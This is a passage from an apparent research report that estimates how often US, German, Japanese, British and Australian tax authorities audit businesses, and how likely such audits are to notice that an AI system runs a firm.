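The same method reproduces TIGTA's figure of 44% for 2014. Open audits have no result yet, so counting them in the total has the same effect as assuming they will end in a change. This makes little difference for 2014, because nearly all of that year's audits had closed, but a large difference for 2021.

The 89% is probably too high, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. If all 1,403 audits still open in September 2025 end in a change, the final no-change rate will be 3,405 ÷ 5,248, or 65%. If none does, it will be 92%. The final rate will fall within that range unless the IRS opens many more audits for 2021, and even 65% is well above TIGTA's figure.

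Audits of partnerships have become much less productive. The no-change rate, the share of audits that change nothing, was about 40% for 2015. It jumped with the returns for 2018, the first year of a new system in which the IRS audits most partnerships as single entities instead of following every adjustment through to each partner. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new system contributed to the increase. Corporate audits are more productive, with 37% of the closed audits of 2021 C corporation returns changing nothing.

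An audit that leaves the tax unchanged could still reveal who runs a firm, since the examiner may meet the managers and read the contracts. But such audits cost the IRS money and bring none in, so the agency has a reason to do fewer of them.

### Why the rates fell

The number of IRS revenue agents, who handle the agency's more complicated audits, fell from 13,879 in fiscal 2010 to 8,526 in fiscal 2019. Over the same period, the number of returns of all kinds that the IRS received each year rose from 230.4 million to 253.0 million. These IRS figures work out to about 16,600 returns per agent in 2010 and about 29,700 in 2019.

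Congress tried to reverse this in 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave the IRS $79.4 billion on top of its ordinary budget, some of it for auditing large partnerships. The IRS expected the money to let it audit 1.0% of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets for the 2026 tax year, ten times the 2019 rate. But Congress has since cut the extra funding to about $26 billion, and $41.8 billion of the cuts came from enforcement. TIGTA reported in March 2026 that the IRS had not estimated how the cuts would affect partnership audits, and that IRS managers would have to reassess the 1.0% goal.

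TIGTA addressed the subject again in an August 2026 report on compliance trends. According to Taxgirl's summary of the report, *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), the IRS used up its extra enforcement money at the end of 2025. The IRS expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion the year before.

IRS staffing rose and fell with its funding. The agency had 20,098 people in examination and collection at the end of fiscal 2023 and 27,217 a year later. Then the government began shrinking the federal workforce, and the number fell to 19,612 by September 2025 and to 17,517 by January 10, 2026. By July 2025, the division that audits corporations and partnerships with more than $10 million in assets had lost 1,331 people, or 19% of its staff, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2025). The program that audits partnerships and similar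 businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year.

Small businesses saw the most abrupt change. In March 2025 the IRS's small-business division stopped opening new audits, and it did not resume before the fiscal year ended in September. Officials there told TIGTA they were unsure what resources they would have. The division usually brings in the largest share of enforcement revenue, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). It would normally handle a business the size of Andon Market, the AI-run store in San Francisco. For about half a year, such a firm had almost no chance of a new income tax audit, even if its return looked unusual. The pause will mainly affect audit rates for tax years 2022 and later.

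Staff cuts explain only part of the fall in partnership audits. The IRS started 6,709 in fiscal 2023, 2,285 in fiscal 2024 and 1,589 in fiscal 2025. Most of the fall came in fiscal 2024, while the agency was still hiring. TIGTA blamed a reorganisation, staff moving between jobs and delays in training, and said the 2025 job losses later made matters worse. New money evidently takes years to produce audits of complicated businesses, and much of this money was gone before then.

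Audit numbers may fall further. Complicated audits can take years to close, so the results for fiscal 2025 partly reflect decisions the IRS made when it had more staff. TIGTA expects the effects of the job losses "to become more apparent over time".

### Whether better targeting makes up for fewer audits

The IRS says it is getting better at choosing which returns to audit. In *Compliance presence*, an online summary of its Data Book, the agency says it is constantly improving its processes to use its resources as efficiently as possible. In September 2023, when it announced a new unit for large partnerships and similar businesses, it predicted that AI would help it select cases and spare taxpayers "needless 'no-change' audits".

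The best evidence for this view is that a few audits account for most of the additional tax that examiners recommend. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 281 audits of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, less than 4% of its C corporation audits. Examiners recommended $8.6 billion in additional tax from them, out of $12.0 billion for all C corporations. That is an average of about $31 million per audit, compared with about $58,000 for corporations with assets under $250,000. The average for large corporations was similar in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when the IRS had a larger workforce, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026).

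But the IRS may not collect all the tax its examiners recommend. The largest corporations disagreed with $7.4 billion of the $8.6 billion, and appeals may reduce that amount. Examiners also recommended $3.7 billion in refunds to companies in the same group.

These figures also don't show that the IRS has become better at choosing whom to audit. Very large companies owe so much tax that even a randomly chosen audit of one could produce a big adjustment. The revenue that the IRS actually collected from audits fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* attributes this largely to the loss of staff. The no-change rate for partnerships has also risen steeply, when it should have fallen if selection had improved much.

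Even perfect audit targeting would do little to reveal AI-run firms, because the IRS looks for the returns with the most underreported tax. It would not audit firms that report their income correctly, whether or not an AI system runs them.

### The chance of an audit over several years

A firm that is not audited one year may be audited the next. If its chance of an audit is p each year and the years are independent, the chance that it goes n years without an audit is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one audit in that time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

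For partnerships in 2021, p was 5,248 ÷ 4,467,584, or about 0.117%. Over ten years the chance of at least one audit is 1 − (1 − 0.00117)¹⁰, or about 1.2%. The same calculation for other kinds of business gives:

| Business | Ten-year chance at 2015 rates | Ten-year chance at 2021 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| S corporation | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| C corporation, assets under $250,000 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
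| C corporation, $10 million to $50 million | 47% | 10% |
| C corporation, $1 billion to $5 billion | 97% | 44% |
| C corporation, $20 billion or more | over 99.9% | 99% |

A corporation with $10 million to $50 million in assets had nearly an even chance of being audited within ten years at 2015 rates, but only a 10% chance at 2021 rates. Someone whose idea of tax enforcement dates from 2015 might therefore overestimate the chance that such a company will come to an examiner's attention.

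The formula also works for a group of firms in a single year, with n as the number of firms. Among 1,000 partnerships, the chance that the IRS audits at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00117)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 69%. On average, it would audit just over one of the 1,000.

The earlier example used an invented audit rate of 1 in 100 and a guess that examiners recognise AI control in 1 audit out of 10. Together these gave a 63% chance that an examiner would recognise at least one of 1,000 AI-run firms within a year. With the real audit rate for partnerships and the same guess about recognition, the chance drops to about 11%. Reaching 63% again would take about 8,500 AI-run partnerships.

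All of these results are approximate, and most of the errors in the ten-year figures make them too high. An examiner who audits a firm's return for one year may go on to audit its returns for neighbouring years. Audits are therefore concentrated in fewer firms than the formula implies.

Firms in the same size class also face different audit rates, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the average rate for corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets is still 1.1%, but the IRS only audits the tenth of them with features that attract audits. Those firms would face a rate of about 11% a year, and about two thirds of them would be audited within ten years. Only about 7% of the whole class would be audited in that time, compared with the 10% in the table. An AI-run firm could belong to either group.

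Audit rates will also change. If the IRS kept starting only 1,589 partnership audits a year, as it did in fiscal 2025, a partnership's chance of being audited over ten years would fall from 1.2% to about 0.35%, and the chance of at least one audit a year among 1,000 partnerships would fall from 69% to about 29%.

The figure for 1,000 partnerships also assumes that the IRS picks each one independently. When it chose 78 of the largest partnerships for its special program, it added others because they had taken part in related transactions. If many AI-run partnerships did business with one another or shared an owner, the IRS would tend to audit them together. It would then be less likely to audit even one of them in a given year, but an audit of one could lead an examiner to many of the others.

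## How often do other countries audit companies?

Each year, Germany audits about 1 in 60 businesses and Japan audits about 1 in 60 companies. Both rates are several times the American one, but a typical small firm in either country still goes decades without an audit. The largest firms get far more attention. Britain assigns an official to each large group, and Germany aims to leave no gap between audits of a large business.

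### What the figures count

The German figures come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), in which the federal government answered questions from members of parliament. The rate is the number of businesses that officials finished auditing in 2024, divided by the 8.8 million they are legally allowed to audit. That total includes sole traders and freelancers as well as companies. The audit count excludes separate audits of payroll tax and value added tax (VAT).

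Japan's National Tax Agency publishes the number of company audits but not the audit rate. *令和６事務年度 法人税等の調査事績の概要* (2025) reports 54,000 field audits of companies in the year to June 2025. An internal agency paper, *調査課の事務運営方針等*, puts the number of companies in June 2018 at about 3.1 million, which implies a rate of about 1.7%. That company count is old, but newer figures from the Sapporo region give a similar rate. Officials there carried out 2,286 field audits in the year to June 2024, according to the region's *法人税の調査事績の概要*, and the region's filing statistics show 123,280 company returns for fiscal 2023, which gives a rate of 1.9%.

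Britain's figures are harder to compare because HMRC's count of "compliance checks" includes checks on individuals. HMRC completed 316,000 of these checks in 2024–25, according to RSM UK's *HMRC accounts*. Britain has about 5.7 million businesses, so even if every check had been on a different business, HMRC would have reached fewer than 6% of them. *Taxing large businesses* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, has much better figures for the roughly 2,000 largest groups.

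| Firms | Count | Number of firms | Rate | Comparable with US rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, all | Audits finished in 2024 | 8,845,817 | 1.7% | Roughly |
| – large | Same | 105,605 | 29.6% | Roughly, but size classes differ |
| – medium | Same | 169,330 | 18.5% | Roughly, but size classes differ |
| – small | Same | 1,075,070 | 2.7% | Roughly, but size classes differ |
| – micro | Same | 7,482,702 | 0.7% | Roughly, but size classes differ |
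| Japan, all companies | Field audits, July 2024 to June 2025 | about 3.1 million (2018) | about 1.7% | Roughly |
| – large companies | Same | 32,053 (2018) | about 5% | Roughly, but size classes differ |
| UK, largest groups | Groups under investigation at any one time | about 2,000 | about 50% | No |

Germany and Japan count the audits they finish in a year, as the IRS used to do. The IRS closed 7,495 audits of C corporations in fiscal 2025, which by that method is about 0.5% of C corporation returns, less than a third of the Japanese rate. The closest American match for the German total is the combined 2021 rate for C corporations, S corporations and partnerships, which was about 0.16%, a tenth of Germany's rate.

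The real gap is probably wider, because the IRS counts audited returns while Germany counts audited businesses. An audit of one company's returns for three years adds three to the IRS total but only one to Germany's, and German audits often cover three years.

Japan's "large" companies are those with capital of at least ¥100 million, which is well under $1 million, plus all foreign companies. Most of them would count as small or medium-sized in the IRS tables, so their audit rate of about 5% is not comparable to the American rate for corporations with $20 billion in assets.

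The British figure cannot be compared with an audit rate because it counts the groups under investigation at one point in time, for any tax. An average group contains about 50 companies and other entities, and an enquiry into one VAT question counts as much as a full review of the accounts.

### Audits have become rarer in Germany and Japan too

Between 2017 and 2023, Germany's audit rate for large businesses fell from 21.8% to 17.8%. The rate for medium businesses fell from 6.3% to 4.6%, for small ones from 3.3% to 2.3%, and for micro-businesses from 1.0% to 0.75%. The German rates fell by about 18% to 30%, while the American rates fell by half or more between the 2015 and 2021 tax years.

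Most of the apparent rise in German audit rates in 2024, including a quadrupling in one year for medium businesses, probably comes from a change in how businesses are classified. Germany redrew its size classes on January 1, 2024, to let officials choose more cases by risk, as a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag (the Bavarian parliament) explains. If the new classes moved many rarely audited businesses down a level, the rates for the upper classes would rise without any extra audits. The rate for micro-businesses, which are the great majority of businesses, hardly changed.

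The number of corporate field audits in Japan has almost halved since the year to June 2019, when there were about 99,000. It fell sharply during the pandemic, recovered to 62,000 in the year to June 2023, and has fallen in both years since, according to the National Tax Agency (2026). The agency has put more effort into cheaper contacts, made by letter, by phone or by inviting someone to the tax office. It made 85,000 of these in the latest year, 13% more than the year before. The additional corporate and consumption tax from field audits still reached a ten-year high of ¥340.7 billion.

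HMRC's total number of checks fell slightly in 2024–25, and TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?* reports a further fall in 2025–26. But the number of investigations it opened into large businesses rose from 1,016 in 2021–22, when the pandemic had cut the caseload, to 1,812 in 2024–25. HMRC is also hiring while the IRS shrinks. It recruited 1,600 compliance officers in 2025–26 and plans to add 5,500 by 2030, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC's annual report for 2025/26*.

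### Continuous supervision of the largest firms

Since 2006, HMRC has tried to deal with large businesses through an ongoing relationship as well as through audits after the event. Its large business directorate covers most groups with a UK turnover above £200 million, and some others with unusually complicated tax affairs. Each group has a customer compliance manager, an official who learns its business, talks to it regularly and brings in specialists when a problem arises. In March 2025, 168 of these managers handled an average of 12 groups each.

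The manager also rates the group from low to high risk in a business risk review. HMRC scrutinises riskier groups more. Of the groups with a rating in March 2025, 1,084 were low risk, 588 moderate, 94 moderate-high and 10 high.

When HMRC suspects that a filed return is wrong, it opens what it calls an intervention. A third of the interventions it opened in 2024–25 began with a disclosure by the business, and 19% came from risk reviews. The average intervention lasted 17 months. At that length, about 2,500 would be open at any one time, so the thousand or so groups under investigation must typically face two or three at once. About 30% of the interventions HMRC closed that year produced no extra tax.

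Officials' questions about governance mostly concern tax. HMRC's published criteria for the risk review cover who is accountable for tax (up to and including the board), whether the firm's systems produce reliable figures, and how open the firm is with HMRC. Large companies must also publish a tax strategy, and a named senior accounting officer must certify each year whether the company's tax accounting arrangements are adequate.

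A group could answer all of this truthfully and satisfactorily while an AI system ran its business. The board could approve the tax strategy and a human finance director could certify the accounting systems, even if the AI system decided what to sell, whom to hire and which rivals to buy. Good answers would also help the group earn a low-risk rating and so face less scrutiny.

HMRC would have a better chance of noticing that AI runs a firm in the conversations around its formal questions. It encourages large businesses to discuss complicated transactions before they file, and it wants its staff to understand the commercial reasons for what a business does. An official who asked for years why a group had bought one company or closed another would probably learn how it made such decisions. HMRC has also used data analysis to search large numbers of emails and documents during interventions.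 Those records could show who made a decision, even if the investigator was only looking for the decision's effect on tax.

This would work much less well for an AI-run subsidiary. The groups contain about 95,000 entities, or some 565 for each compliance manager. A manager who knew the parent company's executives well could easily not know who ran a small company several levels down.

Australia's tax office takes a similar approach to its largest firms, called "justified trust". Its officials look for positive evidence that a firm pays the right amount of tax, instead of accepting its return unless they find a problem. They engage continuously with roughly the hundred largest groups and review the next thousand or so periodically. A review covers the firm's tax governance, any risks the tax office has warned the market about, significant or new transactions, and the reasons its tax result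 differs from its accounting profit.

The Australian reviewers' governance questions cover whether the board has approved a framework for controlling tax risk, who is responsible for what, whether the board hears about important tax issues, and whether anyone tests the controls. For the highest rating, a company has to show that its controls work in practice as well as on paper. These questions have the same limit as HMRC's. The review of significant transactions is more relevant, since a company may need to explain why it made them.

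According to Japan's National Tax Agency, officials use audits of large companies to check how well they govern their tax affairs, and senior officials from the regional tax bureaus meet the companies' top executives. Officials also collect information on a company's past audits and internal governance to help them decide which companies to audit, according to the agency's internal paper. Meeting executives in person may be the most direct chance in any of these systems to notice that no human is in charge. But the meetings are about tax, and an executive who knows little about it would not seem strange, because many leave it to specialists.

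The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that 72% of tax authorities use a version of this approach, according to the National Audit Office. Since 2021 HMRC has compared methods with the authorities in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States.

### Auditing by size class in Germany

German tax offices place every business in one of four classes, from large to micro, according to its turnover or profit. The thresholds vary by industry, so a wholesaler needs more sales than a consultancy to count as large. Under the federal audit regulation, each audit of a large business should normally start with the year after the previous audit period. For smaller businesses, an audit should usually cover no more than three years, and officials may leave the years between audit periods unaudited.

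Dividing the number of businesses in each class by the number of audits gives the average time between them:

- large: 105,605 ÷ 31,210 = 3.4 years
- medium: 169,330 ÷ 31,300 = 5.4 years
- small: 1,075,070 ÷ 28,501 = 38 years
- micro: 7,482,702 ÷ 49,753 = 150 years

If each audit of a large business covers three years, German officials eventually examine about nine in ten of the tax years that large businesses file for. For micro-businesses, the figure would be about one in fifty. The intervals between audits are averages, and the actual gaps vary because officials also choose cases by risk. Some micro-businesses will have several audits while hundreds of others have none.

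Germany needs a lot of staff to do this. Its local tax offices had the equivalent of about 12,400 full-time auditors at the last count, and the federal tax office had another 414. The IRS had 8,526 revenue agents in fiscal 2019, although the US has about four times as many people as Germany.

The extra audits seem to be productive. In 2023, between 27% and 30% of German audits in each size class produced no additional tax. In Japan, officials found errors in 42,000 of their 54,000 corporate audits, so about 22% found none. Definitions vary, but the American share was higher, with 37% of closed audits of 2021 C corporation returns resulting in no change. A shortage of mistakes therefore can't explain the low American audit rates.

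Tax auditors in Germany mainly review a firm's accounts for several years, and the firm must provide people who can explain them. Auditors do not routinely establish who manages the business. Since 2023, German law has allowed tax offices to try out lighter audits for firms with an effective tax control system. Officials judge the system by checking whether the firm identifies its tax risks, records taxable amounts correctly and pays on time. A firm with good procedures could pass even if an AI system set its prices.

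An auditor who visits a large business every three or four years can compare it with what the previous auditor found. If most of its managers had left the payroll in between and sales had kept growing, the auditor would have an obvious reason to ask who had taken over their work. These changes would not prove that an AI system had, since the firm might have outsourced the work or moved it to another company in the group.

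German officials also make quicker visits to businesses. In 2024 they made 19,080 unannounced inspections of cash registers and cash records and 58,952 short visits about VAT, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. They also carried out about 69,000 payroll tax audits and 64,000 special VAT audits. Together with the ordinary audits and a small number of payroll visits, these add up to about 360,000 contacts, or 4 for every 100 businesses.

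A cash register inspection is narrow, but it puts an official in a shop with its staff. The staff of a store like Andon Market would know that an AI system assigned their shifts, and one of them might well mention it. Because of these inspections, a German micro-business is much more likely to meet an official than its audit rate suggests, though the chance in any one year is still small.

### Low coverage of small firms is general, but the US rates are extreme

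The formula used for American firms gives a German micro-business about a 6% chance of at least one ordinary audit in ten years, and a small German business about 24%. An average Japanese company has about a 16% chance, compared with 1.2% for an American partnership at 2021 rates. Most small firms in all three countries can expect to go ten years without an audit, and in the United States nearly all can.

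Three countries are too few to prove a rule, but the main reason for auditing large firms more often applies widely. Audits of large firms bring in far more tax, as they do in the United States. In 2024, German officials found an average of about €242,000 in extra tax per audit of a large business and €23,000 per audit of a micro-business. HMRC's large business directorate brings in or protects an estimated £95 for every £1 it spends on staff pay, compared with £25 for HMRC's compliance work as a whole. Small businesses account for 60% of the tax that HMRC estimates it loses, and large ones for 12%, but there are so many small businesses that officials can visit only a small share of them.

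Suppose the 1,000 AI-run firms in the earlier example were audited at the Japanese rate for all companies. With the same guess about how often examiners recognise AI control, officials would have about an 82% chance of recognising at least one firm as AI-run within a year. The chance would be about 49% at the German rate for micro-businesses and 11% at the rate for American partnerships. Even at the Japanese rate, officials would recognise fewer than two of the 1,000 firms a year on average.

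## How are returns chosen for audit, and would an AI-run firm stand out?

IRS staff choose most returns for audit because something suggests unpaid tax, so a firm's chance of an audit depends partly on how its return looks to them. An AI-run firm's return might well look odd, but its most likely oddities, such as no wages or an owner who does little work, also appear on the returns of many ordinary businesses and are not tax errors in themselves.

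### Scores that predict a change in tax

Since 1969 the IRS has used a formula called the discriminant function to score returns by how much an audit would likely change the tax. Analysts fit the formula to the results of earlier audits, so a return scores highly when it resembles returns on which examiners found errors.

Staff take the highest scores first, but a high score doesn't guarantee an audit. An employee called a classifier reads the return, judges whether it is worth auditing and lists the issues for the examiner. The Government Accountability Office's review *IRS Return Selection* found that the small-business division does not select most of the returns it considers. About 29% of the division's field audits closed in fiscal 2023 had started with a discriminant score, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025).

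Since March 2021, the IRS has used a newer model, the Line Anomaly Recommender, for corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, mainly to find cases for training new examiners. The model estimates each line of a return from the other lines and scores the return by how far the reported figures differ from its estimates. It needs no past audit results because it works from the relationships among lines on current returns.

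A corporation with sales of $100 million and almost no wages could score highly on this model. But the classifiers who review the output do not see the scores, so they would look for a tax problem without knowing that the wages line had made the return stand out.

### Matching, and firms that do not file

The IRS received about 4.5 billion information returns in fiscal 2025, covering wages, interest, card sales, S corporation shareholders' shares of profit and other items. Its computers compare many of them with tax returns, including Forms 1120, 1120-S and 1065, according to the IRS's *Document Matching, Analysis & Case Selection* (2025). When the figures disagree, the system creates a case and sorts it by the type of discrepancy and the amount of tax at stake.

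In the program for personal returns, staff generally take the cases with the largest expected assessment first. They closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits of all kinds, and assessed another $5.9 billion, according to the IRS. A letter about a mismatch does not legally count as an audit.

Matching finds income that a taxpayer left out. If an AI-run firm reported everything it earned, its figures would agree with the third-party reports just as a human-run firm's would.

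A firm that files nothing is easier to notice. For some non-filers, the IRS builds a return from third-party reports and assesses tax on it. It closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal 2025 and assessed nearly $2.9 billion. That program covers individuals, so it could reach the sole owner of an unincorporated business. Third-party reports can also expose a company that doesn't file, but they have gaps because businesses generally do not have to report what they pay a corporation for goods or services.

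These reports can show that a business exists and owes a return, but not who runs it. The IRS does count workers in one matching program, which uses wage statements to identify employers with enough full-time staff to come under federal health insurance rules. The IRS could use the same data to find firms with surprisingly few workers for their sales, but the program is designed to find firms with many workers.

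### Campaigns, related returns, tips and random samples

The IRS sometimes starts with an issue and then looks for returns that have it. It can do this through a campaign of letters or audits, or through a smaller "compliance initiative project". These projects exist to correct a particular kind of tax noncompliance, and handing decisions to an AI system is not noncompliance, though officials could in theory run a project on AI-run firms.

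An audit can also spread to related returns. If a partnership under audit has sold property to another partnership, the examiner may need the second return to understand the sale. This would matter for AI-run firms that trade with one another only after one of them had been chosen for audit for some other reason.

Tips are the only selection method that lets someone tell the IRS directly that an AI system runs a firm. The IRS lists whistleblowers and third-party information among its sources for selecting returns, and a current or dismissed employee could send a tip. But the IRS says an audit is meant to check whether the taxpayer reported income, expenses and credits accurately, so a tip that mentioned AI but alleged no tax error would give officials little reason to open an audit.

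The IRS also audits random samples through its National Research Program, which measures how much tax people fail to report and supplies data for the discriminant function. The program sampled more than 10,900 personal returns for the 2017 and 2019 tax years, and TIGTA (2022) concluded that the original selection was random. Random sampling is the only method that would select AI-run businesses in proportion to their numbers, even if their returns looked ordinary. If 1 in 1,000 of the sampled returns had come from the owner of an AI-run business, the samples would have contained about 11 such returns, but the examiners would still have had to notice that AI was running the businesses.

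### The Large Partnership Compliance program

The IRS's most ambitious attempt to choose business returns with AI is a program it set up in 2021 for the largest partnerships. Specialists in domestic and international tax identified transactions with a high risk of misstating a partnership's income, gains, expenses or losses, and the IRS and a contractor built a model based on those transactions. The model also looked for outliers, such as expenses that were higher than other partnerships'. TIGTA redacted many details in its March 2026 account of the program, but every risk it names concerns tax.

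For the 2021 tax year, the IRS ran the model on 282,884 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets. From these it identified 1,617 as "large" under a definition it keeps secret. The model then assessed the risk of those 1,617, which the IRS had not marked as suspicious.

Staff selected 150 of the 1,617, spread across industries, for closer review. They chose 78 partnerships to audit and added four because of related transactions, for a total of 82. These partnerships had more than $10 billion in assets on average.

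By the end of December 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92%) with no change. TIGTA withheld how many of the other three ended in an adjustment and how many closed without an audit. Another 43 audits were still in progress, and three returns had no examiner yet.

The final no-change rate will probably be lower than 92%, but even if every remaining case ends in a change, it will be 40% (33 of 82). TIGTA thought the IRS might need to refine its models further.

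The IRS ran the model only once for that tax year, so the model left out 2,204 returns that partnerships filed after February 2023. The IRS has agreed to run it several times a year in future.

This program would have been little use for finding AI-run firms. A partnership with $50 million in assets was probably too small to be among the 1,617, whoever managed it. For the very large partnerships that were included, the IRS had detailed returns, specialist advice and a model built for the purpose, and so far it has found few tax errors. It would presumably do worse at finding AI management, which neither the specialists nor the model was meant to detect.

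### Letters about balance sheets that did not match

In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets at the end of one year did not match those at the start of the next. Partnerships must attach an explanation for such a discrepancy, and these had not. The IRS gave them 30 days to provide one, correct the balance sheet or ask for 15 more days.

A third of them, 163 partnerships, did not answer. The IRS accepted 138 of the 320 replies and rejected 182, for reasons such as insufficient evidence. That left 345 partnerships, or 71%, without a satisfactory explanation, and the IRS audited none of them over it.

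The main reason was a lack of time. Two revenue agents were supposed to review each reply simultaneously, but the IRS was short of staff, so the second agent started only after the first had finished. The delay mattered because the IRS avoids opening an audit in the last year of the three-year limit for assessing more tax. In April 2024 officials decided to use the staff for higher-priority work, including the Large Partnership Compliance program. As of December 2025, managers still intended to draw lessons from the letters but told TIGTA this was not a priority.

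A mismatched balance sheet is a visible error, and the IRS had already asked about it in writing. If 345 unresolved mismatches led to no audits, a low wage bill, which breaks no rule, seems unlikely to lead to one on its own.

### What might look unusual about an AI-run firm

The most obvious sign of an AI-run firm would be sales without wages, but that also describes most businesses in the United States. The Census Bureau (2025) counted 36.4 million businesses in 2023, of which 30.4 million had no paid employees. Businesses without paid employees took in $1.8 trillion, or about $59,000 each. Their number grew by an average of 2.7% a year from 2012 to 2023, more than twice as fast as the number of businesses with employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025).

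Most of them are self-employed people, but many are companies or partnerships. The table compares estimates based on percentages from the Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) with the number of returns the IRS received. The shares are rough because the years and definitions differ.

| Type of business | Without employees, 2022 | Returns filed for 2021 | Approximate share |
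|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships | 2.2 million | 4.5 million | 49% |
| S corporations | 1.3 million | 5.1 million | 26% |
| C corporations and other | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 29% |

A missing payroll might stand out more in a firm with high sales, but such firms do exist. The Census Bureau (2025) has a size class for businesses without employees that take in more than $5 million. Other firms have many workers but no payroll because they lease their whole staff from a company that acts as the legal employer.

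The Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* acknowledges that the bureau has no reliable way to identify firms that lease all their workers. The bureau therefore sets a maximum for receipts in each industry and assumes that any business above it has workers, even if it reports no payroll. For example, it leaves a restaurant with large sales and no payroll out of its count of nonemployer businesses. It would probably also assume that a successful AI-run restaurant had workers.

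Ranking firms by profit per worker has similar problems. The IRS would first have to count each firm's workers from its wage statements. Landlords and investors would then rank near the top. Property businesses made up 10.6% of businesses without employees in 2022 but took in 20.0% of the receipts. An AI-run firm may also be unprofitable, as Andon Market was.

If a classifier found heavy spending on computing among a firm's deductions, that would show only that the firm uses software. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 7.6% of businesses used AI between September 2024 and August 2025. Even if that share applied only to the 6.4 million small firms with employees, about 486,000 firms would be using AI, and its use has grown since then. Presumably few of those firms have handed their management over to AI.

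An officer spending little time on the business is a better clue, because it concerns who does the work. But partnerships and small corporations don't have to report how much time their officers spend on the business, and neither do the roughly half of S corporations that report no officers' pay.

Looking for several of these features together would narrow the search, though perhaps not by much. Government auditors found that tens of thousands of S corporations a year had high profits, a single owner and no pay for any officer.

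### S corporations that pay their officers nothing

That count came from a dispute about tax on wages, which is the closest precedent for the IRS pursuing a firm over something unusual about who does its work. To stop owners from avoiding payroll tax by taking their salary as profit, the law requires an S corporation to pay a reasonable wage to any officer who does more than minor work for it and takes money out.

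There is no formula for a reasonable wage. Courts consider the officer's training, duties, time and effort, and what similar businesses pay, according to the IRS's *Wage Compensation for S Corporation Officers* (2008). An officer who does no more than minor work, and is neither paid nor owed pay for it, does not count as an employee.

TIGTA's *Efforts to Address the Compliance Risk of Underreporting* (2021) looked for likely violations among S corporation returns that the IRS received from 2016 to 2018. It found 266,095 returns that the IRS had not selected for a field audit and that showed a single shareholder, profits above $100,000 and no officers' pay. Their combined profit was $108 billion, or about $406,000 per return, and the owners took out $69 billion.

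TIGTA then estimated what these companies should have paid, using officers' pay at S corporations with similar profits in the same industries. By this method, the companies failed to report nearly $25 billion in wages and may have avoided about $3.3 billion in payroll tax. The IRS objected that industry codes can be wrong and that pay varies a lot from case to case. A few of the owners may have been passive investors. But 219,600 of the returns came from industries such as construction, law, dentistry and restaurants, which presumably required someone to do the work.

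TIGTA estimated that IRS examiners checked officers' pay on only about 0.1% of S corporation returns. They often passed over the issue even during an audit. TIGTA looked at 3,172 audits of single-owner companies with receipts of at least $250,000 and no officers' pay. In 1,406 of them, or 44%, it found no record that anyone had considered the pay. Some of that may be poor record-keeping. When the IRS rechecked 20 of these cases, it found that six of the companies had paid the owner a wage.

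The IRS had a team that checked officers' pay through employment tax audits. It closed 12,362 cases from fiscal 2016 to 2018, with an average result of $17,726 per return. In August 2020 the agency started a national project on officers' pay, which had assigned 269 returns for audit by the time of TIGTA's review. The staff running the project did not know that the employment tax team existed.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS reassess the risk and adjust its audit plan, consider thresholds for when to examine officers' pay, and use the employment tax team's results to develop alternatives to audits. The IRS rejected all three. It said its plan already covered the issue adequately and thresholds could divert staff from bigger problems. It also feared that sending warning letters instead of auditing could make the tax harder to collect later.

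*A Tax Policing Paradox* (2025), by a professor at Brooklyn Law School, blames the rule's subjective standard. It argues that when an examiner misses underpaid wages, the owner keeps underpaying and others learn that the risk is low. It proposes that Congress adopt an objective standard, which it argues taxpayers would be more likely to obey and the IRS more likely to enforce.

An AI-run S corporation whose only owner collected the profits and did almost nothing would look just like the companies in TIGTA's count. Unlike most of them, it might owe no wages, because its owner really did only minor work. If an examiner asked why the owner drew no salary, the owner's best answer would be that an AI system ran the business. Questions about officers' pay may therefore be the part of an income tax audit most likely to reveal AI control, though an objective rule might make those questions unnecessary.

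### Whether better data analysis could pick out AI-run firms

The IRS had 126 uses for AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, although 61% were still in development, according to *IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence in Tax Enforcement*, an alert from the law firm Olshan. Someone who expects tax data to expose AI-run firms could reasonably blame the poor results so far on early tools. A better model could combine a company's return with its wage statements, officers' reported hours and earlier returns to detect changes such as managers leaving while sales grew.

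Some of this would need only modest changes. The Line Anomaly Recommender already flags figures that do not fit together, and TIGTA has suggested that the IRS also use its models to find unusual trends over several years and compare firms with industry benchmarks. According to TIGTA's study of officers' pay, a similar model chose issues for audit better than human classifiers in a pilot on personal returns.

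But an anomaly model can only find unusual firms. To separate AI-run firms from those with leased staff or a retired owner, analysts would need to train a model on examples of each, and the IRS has no set of returns from firms it knows to be AI-run. Its examiners log each issue they check under a three-digit code, such as 512 for officers' pay in an S corporation, along with any adjustment. To build one, the agency would have to add a code for who makes the firm's decisions and have examiners ask about it, ideally in a random sample of businesses. If Delaware sets up its proposed scheme for AI-managed companies, those firms could provide examples too, but they might not resemble firms that don't disclose their use of AI.

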